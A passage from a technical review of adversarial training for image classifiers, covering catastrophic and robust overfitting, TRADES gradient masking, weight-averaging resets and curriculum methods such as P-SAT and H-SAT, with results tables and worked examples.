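Estimating curvature usually requires extra passes through the network, but g′ takes little extra computation because the backward pass that updates the weights already starts from the attacked image. Extending that pass by one layer gives the gradient with respect to the input. SORA uses this information in the next batch and smooths it with a running average. It also replaces a in the numerator with a fixed value of 0.02, caps the step at 2ε, and gives each colour value of each pixel a random step between zero and the computed size.

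With these settings at 8/255, the step reaches the cap whenever r is above about 0.68, which it was for nearly the whole run on CIFAR-10. The curvature estimate therefore had very little effect there, leaving a random start with random step sizes. This is close to N-FGSM, and so were the results. Accuracy against PGD-10 was 48.6%, compared with 48.7% for N-FGSM, and clean accuracy was slightly higher.

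The adaptive step mattered on PathMNIST, where SORA adjusted it throughout the run and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the curvature-based step cut accuracy against PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. This supports the idea that FGSM training fails when the attack overshoots a peak in the loss.

However, Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's constants partly by trying values on PathMNIST, and the result there is sensitive to them. Changing the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy against PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%. TissueMNIST is better evidence that SORA works without tuning, because they used the same constants there and got 47.4% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, although that doesn't beat N-FGSM.

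SORA is also less robust than some alternatives at large radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it scored 27.1% against PGD-10, about two points below N-FGSM, though its clean accuracy was six points higher. With the vision transformer on PathMNIST, SORA reached 25.7% under AutoAttack, while two-step PGD training reached 43.1%, so adding a second attack step can improve robustness more than choosing a single step well.

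### Adversarial examples with a lower loss

An attack step is supposed to raise the loss but sometimes lowers it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples and links them to the start of a collapse. Lin counted these examples after each weight update in a random-start FGSM run at 16/255, which collapsed in the ninth epoch, and compared the count with robust accuracy.

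Lin attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. A slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples. Training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more abnormal examples, and so on until FGSM no longer finds inputs that fool the network. This would explain why the change is so sudden, which the loss of linearity alone would not. In Lin's experiments, a penalty that suppressed abnormal examples prevented the collapse.

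In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the share of abnormal examples in each batch rose only after gradient alignment had begun to fall, which is a problem for this account. The loop may therefore speed up a collapse that something else started.

The penalty does not work on every dataset either. On PathMNIST, a network trained with it scored 1.9% under AutoAttack, and a search over the penalty's three settings did not produce a robust network. In many of those runs, suppressing catastrophic overfitting led to the other failure, collapse to a constant classifier, with the network predicting the most common class for every image.

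### Perturbations as triggers

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network predicts the label from the perturbation rather than the image. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a particular pattern, or trigger, in its input. This would explain how accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on clean images, which have no perturbation.

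To test it, they kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and added a training loss term that favored perturbations different from their class average. This should make it harder for the network to rely on a shared pattern. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained with random-start FGSM ended with 0% accuracy against PGD-10 without the term and 34% with it. The term also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

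Backdoor defences also helped. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could restore a collapsed run, but Zhao and colleagues report that the collapse tended to return. Collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average, and penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable, with a final accuracy of 36% against PGD-10 and 16% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent the loss of robustness.

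These experiments show that the remedies work, but they don't establish that triggers are the cause. The extra term makes perturbations more varied, and so do random starts and N-FGSM, which rest on no theory of triggers. More direct measurements are less favourable to the theory:

- If perturbations told the network which class it was seeing, they should differ clearly between classes. In the collapsed network they barely did, and the distance that Zhao and colleagues measured between classes was zero.
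- Perturbations for images of the same class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the class-specific part of the perturbation is weak and hidden by the rest. That is possible, but it makes the trigger hard to observe independently of the remedies it is supposed to explain.

### Drift in the weights

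All these explanations concern the attack or the loss around each image. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) instead studies how the weights move during a collapse. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, so its findings still need independent replication.

Pan trained a ResNet18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5%. To see what happened within that epoch, Pan repeated the training and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights, w. The other was their exponential moving average, w̄, which changes slightly after each update:

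w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. During the 100 batches of the collapse, the current weights' accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD-10 throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

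Closer tracking showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, which is consistent with the loss of linearity coming first. Images that the network classified by a narrow margin before the collapse tended to fail earliest, and about 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image.

After the collapse, the network's robust accuracy was still 86% under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, even though PGD-10 broke the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, so the result fits the pattern of epsilon overfitting. It also shows that monitoring a run with a short attack is risky, because the attack can miss a collapse.

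#### The interpolation test

Pan next moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

At α = 0 these are the averaged weights, and at α = 1 the current ones. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the training attack at each point on the line. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line. But for the six later pairs, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy against PGD-10, with a sharp drop between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8.

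The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the line than at the other end, and no barrier of higher loss separated the two. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Gradient descent then does little to correct the drift, and random variation between batches can carry the weights out of the robust region.

The flat line is a clear and useful result, but it doesn't prove that random drift caused the collapse. Pan computed the training loss with the single-step attack, which no longer finds high losses once the network has collapsed. If FGSM lands beyond the peak, as in the example with the quadratic loss, the training loss will be low even though the network isn't robust. The result is therefore compatible with lost linearity, and may only show how that failure appears in the weights.

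A simpler explanation for why the average stayed robust during the collapse is that it lagged behind the new weights. These make up only about 5% of the average after 100 updates and about 26% after 600. Robustness on the line dropped only beyond α = 0.6, so the lag alone would probably have kept the average robust for this long.

Longer records suggest that averaging the weights sometimes does more than delay collapse. Pan examined 11 collapses on CIFAR-10 in the published logs of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares 21 training methods. The averaged weights also collapsed in four of these cases, 6 to 24 epochs later, but in the other seven they had not collapsed by the end of the 100-epoch run. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine cases.

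Pan argues informally that averaging cancels the drift, but the argument's assumptions are inconsistent. Pan assumes the drift is stationary when calculating the average but steadily growing when calculating the current weights. If the weights followed a random walk, their average would wander increasingly far too. Before measuring the averaged network, Pan also had to use 4,096 training images to recompute the statistics stored in its batch normalisation layers, which many image networks use to rescale layer inputs. With the old statistics, the network performed no better than chance.

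Pan took the parts of the network whose weights had changed most during a collapse and restored them to their healthy values. This raised accuracy against PGD-10 only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% in the healthy network. The damage was widespread, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that the fault lies in a few outlying weights. However, the two studies used different radii and examined different groups of weights, so the conflict doesn't settle the question.

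### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights have collapsed, training can resume from the average. Pan's rule measures accuracy against PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If this accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the rule replaces the current weights with the average. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in each observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch.

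For the main results, Pan applied this rule to a method other than plain FGSM. That method starts from random noise, runs both the clean and the attacked image through the network, and penalises differences between the two outputs. It is strong when it works, but without the reset rule, two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack.

The results below are from AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and LIET is an earlier single-step method by Pan and colleagues.

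| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

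Only the row for Pan's method comes from new training runs. The other rows are released results from *FastAT Benchmark*. Using a common benchmark makes it harder to weaken the competing methods by tuning them badly, but this comparison is not independent, because Pan wrote *FastAT Benchmark* with Xin Yao. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy against PGD-10, so plain FGSM scores well above zero despite its collapses.

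Pan's method gains around half a percentage point over LIET under AutoAttack, which may be a real difference because results varied across seeds by only about 0.2 points or less. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, however, LIET scored higher, with 56.0% compared with 54.6% for Pan's method. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so its ranking deserves more weight. Pan's method took 1.05 hours to train, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster single-step methods and about two hours for PGD.

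Very little of this success can be due to the resets. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered in the runs reported in the table, so those scores come entirely from the underlying method. On CIFAR-10, it triggered in only one of four runs. One of the two seeds that had collapsed without the rule finished its run with the rule without a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers, which can change which seeds collapse.

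The evidence for the reset comes mainly from the one seed in which it triggered. That run finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the detection rule missed the first bad epoch. The run was reset one epoch later, to an average that had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no detection rule, gave 50.0%. These comparisons are good evidence that returning to the average rescued this run, and that a delay of one epoch was enough to make the reset fail.

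The reset failed on plain FGSM training. The guarded run scored 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's ordinary FGSM result, and a version that continuously pulled the weights towards the average scored 0%. With no limit on resets, the rule made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the failure to the drift in plain FGSM having a consistent direction, which pulls the average along and soon leaves no robust weights to return to. This complicates the theory, because Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM but demonstrated the remedy on a different method.

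The rule can also miss a collapse. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy against PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59% while accuracy against 50-step PGD on the test set fell to 26%. Four guarded runs ended without a collapse, but Pan calculates that this result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

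## Robust overfitting and false robustness in multi-step training

Training against PGD helps avoid catastrophic overfitting because a multi-step attack is much less likely to overshoot a peak in the loss. But it takes several times as much computation as single-step training, and it doesn't make training stable. Robust accuracy on test data can decline for the whole second half of a run, and one popular multi-step method sometimes produces networks with masked gradients.

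### Robustness that fades after its peak

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test set, the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under attack, dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training data kept falling. Test error rarely rises like this in ordinary training, which is why people usually train for as long as they can.

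This robust overfitting appeared on all four datasets tested. The table gives errors in per cent at the epoch with the lowest robust error and at the end of training. The radius is 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
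| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have had no reason to stop training. The ImageNet figures came from further training a published network and were very noisy.

A low learning rate seems to matter more for robust overfitting than a sudden cut in the rate, although the timing suggests the cut is the cause. Smoother schedules also led to robust overfitting, and their best robust error was worse. On SVHN, where the learning rate started ten times lower, robust error began to rise before any cut.

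Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, but a training log shows them differently:

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often within one epoch | Over many epochs |
| Attack that shows it | One stronger than the training attack | The training attack itself |
| Data that show it | Training or test images | Only images held out from training |
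| Likely cause | The training attack is too weak | The network fits its training images too closely |

Rice and colleagues also separated catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting experimentally. Their FGSM training with a random start collapsed when the step was 10/255. With a step of 7/255 it didn't collapse, but robust error still gradually rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, so avoiding catastrophic overfitting is not enough to avoid robust overfitting. The two could still share an underlying cause, and Lin proposes a single framework for treating both.

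### Stopping the run early

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy, which is different from stopping the attack early within each training step. In 2020, this remedy changed how researchers saw several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training described below, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, apparently a large improvement over plain PGD training, but that figure came from a network saved soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

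They then also picked the best epoch for plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result, so much of the apparent gain from TRADES had come from when training stopped.

Both results are slightly optimistic because the epoch was chosen using the test set. To measure how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose the epoch for a smaller network, a ResNet18. The chosen network had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points above the 46.7% of the best epoch.

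Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Masking random patches of the images gave a robust error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalizing large weights gave 53% or more. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier helped more, with a robust error of 40.2% at the best epoch. But robust error varied so much between epochs that it averaged 47.1% at the end, so even this method needed early stopping.

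Early stopping saves the best network from a run, but it doesn't explain why later networks are worse. It also depends on the validation attack. If the network masks its gradients, PGD accuracy can rise while true robustness falls, and early stopping will then select a bad epoch.

### Why test robustness declines

One explanation is that the network memorises training images it cannot learn properly. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier findings that memorising hard examples lowers the training loss but raises test error. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested a version of this idea by varying the number of such images in the training set.

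Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. The number was 8,979 for a smaller network and 1,559 for a much larger one, so it depends on the network as well as the images.

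A few such images could matter because the logistic loss gives them much larger gradients than images the network has already learned. An image with a score of 5 in favour of the correct answer contributes a gradient of only about 0.007 with respect to the score, while an image with a score of 0 contributes 0.5, about 75 times as much. Late in training, the unlearnable images can therefore dominate the weight updates. If the network can't represent the feature that would classify them robustly, it can still lower the loss by memorising noise in each image. An attacker can then exploit the network's sensitivity to that noise.

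Lee and Chung proved that this happens in an idealised two-layer network. The network's robust test error approaches zero without unlearnable examples, but a small share of them leaves it near 50% or higher, no better than guessing between the two classes. The proof assumes that only the test attack can alter the noisy parts of the input, which makes the training attack weaker. This differs from the usual case of robust overfitting, where the decline is visible under the training attack itself.

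Lee and Chung's experiment on real images is more persuasive. They built training sets from images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, then replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As that share rose, PGD training lost more robust accuracy on test data, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. This is good evidence that such images make robust overfitting worse, but not that they are the main cause on the full dataset, because the experiment excluded the nearly 23,000 images that only some of the networks classified correctly.

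Rice and colleagues found a significant gap between the best and final robust error at every network width they tried, which is also in some tension with the idea that unlearnable images cause the decline. Larger networks have fewer such images, so they might be expected to suffer less. A possible explanation is that they are also better at memorising the few that remain.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest a different cause of robust overfitting. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs. But they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and a label that gives all the probability to "car" penalises this. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features, even though these features help it resist attacks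 on new images.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked images. They averaged the contributions within each class, then added up the positive similarities between classes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy at those three points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. The final network was more robust than the one at epoch 10 despite relying much less on shared features, so shared features can't be the whole explanation. These measurements are also only correlations, since Wei and colleagues didn't remove the shared features to see whether robustness fell.

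If either explanation is right, softer labels should help. In adversarial distillation, a network learns to match the class probabilities of an already robust teacher network instead of fixed labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. With a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points from its peak, and the final networks scored 40.7% under AutoAttack. With a teacher that was uncertain about them, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points and the final score was 50.6%.

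They also tested whether a more robust teacher produces a more robust student. Across a wider collection of teachers, the student's robustness correlated negatively with the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and positively with the teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable images. This rules out teacher robustness as a good guide, but it doesn't distinguish between memorisation and lost shared features, because a confident teacher's probabilities are close to fixed labels and would discourage shared features too.

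*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports robust overfitting even in a method that guards against shifts in the whole data distribution. It attributes the overfitting mainly to ignoring the statistical error that comes from training on a limited sample. This explanation is compatible with the other two, and with the benefit that Rice and colleagues got from extra images.

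### TRADES and false robustness

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to control the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Its loss for one example is:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's class probabilities on the attacked input differ from those on the clean input, and β weights this difference. The attack is optimized only to change the network's output, so it does not use the correct label, unlike the attack in ordinary PGD training.

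Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. The total loss is 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 6, where the divergence accounts for 93% of it.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES runs that differed only in random seed could end very differently. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a ten-step attack at 8/255, mostly on CIFAR-100. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight percentage points lower under the gradient-free Square Attack than under PGD-10. Such a gap is a standard symptom of gradient masking.

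The number of unstable runs out of ten, at a learning rate of 0.1, was:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at batch size 128 prevented the failure at β = 3 but not at β = 1. At batch size 256, only one of 18 CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, compared with five of nine on Tiny-ImageNet. The earlier comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training used CIFAR-10, so masked gradients probably did not distort it.

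At β = 3 and batch size 256, stable runs averaged 24.4% accuracy against PGD-10 and 20.1% against AutoAttack, while unstable runs averaged 27.6% and 12.9%. Anyone choosing between seeds by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust networks. The lower AutoAttack accuracy also shows that the unstable runs had lost real robustness.

### Measuring whether the attack has converged

PGD accuracy hardly changed when a run became unstable, so Li and colleagues tracked a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which researchers also use to schedule attack strength. If xᵏ is the input after k attack steps, then:

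FOSC(xᵏ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x + δ − xᵏ, ∇ₓL(xᵏ)⟩

= ε‖∇ₓL(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x, ∇ₓL(xᵏ)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. FOSC estimates how much higher the loss could go elsewhere in the box if its slope stayed the same as where the attack ended. A value of zero means following that slope can't raise the loss any further within the box.

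The curved loss from the discussion of FGSM, 4(δ/ε)(1 − δ/ε), gives an example. At the peak, δ = ε/2, the slope and FOSC are both zero. At δ = ε/4, the slope is 2/ε and the attack could still move 3ε/4 to the edge, so FOSC is 1.5. At δ = ε, where FGSM lands, the slope is −4/ε and the opposite edge is 2ε away, so FOSC is 8.

A high FOSC means that the attack hasn't converged, but a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust, because very large outputs can mask the gradient by making it round to zero, and FOSC is then zero too. FOSC suits the TRADES failure because the gradients there are nonzero but lead the attack in inconsistent directions.

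Li and colleagues examined an unstable run in which FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102. In several batches of that epoch, the norm of the weight gradient spiked. The KL term's contribution to the gradient spiked too, while the cross-entropy term's contribution stayed fairly steady. The gradient's direction also changed sharply after the weight updates in those batches. One would expect this if small changes in the weights were moving the worst-case input a long way, but the measurements don't establish that cause.

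In some epochs, accuracy was also higher on attacked training images than on clean ones. The same happens in networks trained with FGSM after a collapse, so using a ten-step attack doesn't stop a network from learning to defeat the attack it trains on.

The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss for updating the weights but generated the perturbations with ordinary PGD, which uses the correct label. The failure almost disappeared, and AutoAttack accuracy was 20.0%, the same as in stable TRADES runs, although clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%. The failure therefore seems to come from using the KL term to generate the attack, not simply from including it in the training loss.

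### Recovery, added noise and weight perturbation

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and FOSC fell almost to zero at epoch 142, then the weight-gradient norm fell at epoch 143. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large update, which moved the weights out of the region where the attack failed.

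Their remedy is meant to cause such an update deliberately. It measures FOSC on validation images after each epoch and, if the value is above a threshold, adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. In the run that failed at epoch 102, FOSC returned to normal after noise was added once. On the seeds that had been unstable, the remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in stable runs.

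Some of this gain may not come from the noise. The method also does not save a network whose FOSC is above the threshold, so it would avoid many bad networks even if the noise did nothing. The drop in FOSC after the noise suggests that the noise does help, but a comparison with the saving rule alone would have been more convincing. The reported averages cover only CIFAR-100 at one setting.

Li and colleagues had first tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020 and which researchers commonly use against robust overfitting. AWP attacks the weights as well as the inputs:

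min over θ of max over v of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Training first attacks the inputs, then shifts the weights to raise the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, undoes the shift and applies the gradient to the original weights. This favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and such minima often generalise better.

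AWP did not fix the TRADES failure. With a limit of 0.5%, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1 and all ten at β = 3, compared with seven of ten at β = 3 without AWP. Three extra failures could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that AWP makes the problem worse. At β = 3, the networks averaged 31.8% accuracy against PGD-10 but only 16.2% against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues suspect that small rugged areas survive the flattening. A related reason may be that AWP flattens the loss with respect to the weights, while PGD searches a loss surface that is rugged with respect to the input. The result is little evidence about AWP's value against robust overfitting, which is a different failure.

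Raising β is a simpler way to avoid the problem. When Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training, all three runs at β = 1 were unstable, averaging 62.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The three runs at β = 6 were stable and averaged 55.7% and 24.4%.

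## Progressive hardening by limiting how difficult each example may be

On MNIST, raising ε gradually from zero got training past the point where it otherwise stalls. But this gives every image the same radius at each step, even though a tiny change flips the network's prediction on some images, while on others no change within the full radius does. Another way to start with easier examples is to limit how badly the network may fail on each altered image, and to relax that limit as training goes on.

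The term "progressive hardening" comes from a 2020 preprint by Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, which introduced adversarial training with early stopping (ATES). ATES stops the attack early, not the training run. It ends PGD on an image before all the steps are taken, and allows harder examples later in training. The aim was to lose less clean accuracy and to prevent collapse to a constant classifier at large ε. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) independently proposed a similar method.

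The 2021 revision of the preprint, *SAT*, replaced ATES with two methods, P-SAT and H-SAT. P-SAT measures difficulty using the network's output probabilities, and H-SAT uses the curvature of the loss. SAT stands for "smooth adversarial training". *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method that replaces ReLU units with smooth ones.

### The curriculum loss

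Training on easy examples before hard ones is called curriculum learning. Sitawarin and colleagues trace the idea to an older technique for difficult optimisation problems: solve a smoothed version of the problem, use the solution as the starting point for a less smooth version, and repeat until the problem is the original one. They apply this to adversarial training by adding a constraint to the inner maximisation:

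C(x, λ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ψ(x + δ) ≤ λ

C is the curriculum loss, ψ measures how difficult the altered input is, and λ is the highest difficulty allowed. Training starts with a small λ and raises it to 1, where the limit no longer has any effect and C equals the worst-case loss used in ordinary adversarial training.

Several other schedules are special cases. If ψ is the size of the perturbation, raising λ is the same as raising ε. Dynamic adversarial training (DAT), from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2019), instead limits how close the attack may come to convergence. Customised adversarial training, which Sitawarin and colleagues call CAT20, gives each image its own radius and tries to keep the altered image on the decision boundary.

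### How P-SAT works

P-SAT measures difficulty by the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct class:

ψ(x) = (highest probability of any wrong class) − (probability of the correct class)

The gap is close to −1 when the network is confidently right, 0 on the decision boundary and close to 1 when the network is confidently wrong. For each batch, P-SAT then does the following:

1. Start each image at a random point inside its box.
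2. Compute ψ at the current point.
3. If ψ is at most λ, take one PGD step. Otherwise, leave the image where it is.
4. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Update the weights using the ordinary loss on the resulting images.

Once an image exceeds the limit, P-SAT leaves it unchanged for the rest of the attack. P-SAT checks the limit only before each step, so the last step can push the image past the limit.

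For example, the two-input classifier from the first section gives x = (0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.6, which favours the correct answer A. Suppose ε is 0.4, the step size is 0.08, and, for simplicity, the attack starts at x itself. Each step then lowers the score by 0.24.

| Steps taken | Score | Probability of A | ψ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.29 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
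| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.04 |

With λ = 0, the attack stops after three steps, as soon as the answer flips. With λ = 0.1 it takes four steps, and with λ = 0.2 or more it takes all five, as ordinary PGD would.

At λ = 0, P-SAT takes no attack steps on an image that the network already misclassifies. An untrained network with ten classes gets about nine in ten images wrong, so training begins almost like ordinary training on noisy images. As the network improves, more images fall under the limit and P-SAT attacks them. This probably helps it avoid the stall at large ε. Ordinary pretraining did not help in the experiments by Shaeiri and colleagues. P-SAT differs from it by starting the attacks as soon as the network gets images right.

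The perturbations grow during the run because a higher λ allows longer attacks and a more robust network needs a larger perturbation to reach the same gap. Sitawarin and colleagues confirmed this growth on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. P-SAT therefore acts much like a rising ε adjusted to each image.

### Why stopping early is exact for two classes

With two classes, the limit on the gap is also a limit on the loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the wrong class has probability 1 − p and the gap is 1 − 2p. Therefore:

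ψ ≤ λ means 1 − 2p ≤ λ

which means p ≥ (1 − λ)/2

which means L = −log p ≤ −log((1 − λ)/2)

Call this last value γ, the cap on the loss.

| λ | Lowest allowed probability of the correct class | Cap on the loss, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0 | none |

The curriculum loss is then the maximum of min(L, γ) over the box. If no perturbation in the box raises L to γ, the cap has no effect and the problem is the usual one of maximizing L with PGD. If some perturbation does raise L to γ, it maximizes the capped loss, so the attack can stop as soon as it finds one. Early termination therefore solves the two-class problem, as long as PGD finds the maximum when no perturbation reaches γ.

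The proof covers the attack but not the weight updates. When an attack can push the loss on an image above γ, the capped loss equals γ and stays there under small changes in the weights. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the image would contribute nothing to training. P-SAT instead uses the uncapped loss at the point where the attack stopped, so the image still moves the weights towards the right answer. This is sensible, but P-SAT therefore does not strictly minimise the curriculum loss, even with two classes.

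With more classes, the same gap can go with very different losses. A gap of zero could mean that two classes have 50% each, for a loss of 0.69, or that all ten classes have 10% each, for a loss of 2.30. The cap is now

γ = −log((highest probability of any wrong class) − λ)

and it changes as the perturbation changes. An attack that stops the first time it passes the limit may miss another allowed perturbation with a higher loss. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore call early termination a heuristic in this case. It ignores the cap when choosing the direction of each step and only checks whether the limit has been passed. All their experiments used ten or 100 classes, so the exact result does not apply to any of them.

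### H-SAT and its measure of curvature

The gradient of the worst-case loss can jump further when ε is larger, and H-SAT is designed to avoid examples that make the loss surface rough. It measures difficulty by the sharpness of the loss at the attacked image, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later gave some support to this motivation. In their theory, adversarial training strengthens the influence of the Hessian, which makes the weights more likely to oscillate.

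However, low curvature doesn't always mean that an example is easy. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the correct class:

| Score for the correct answer | p | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.007 |

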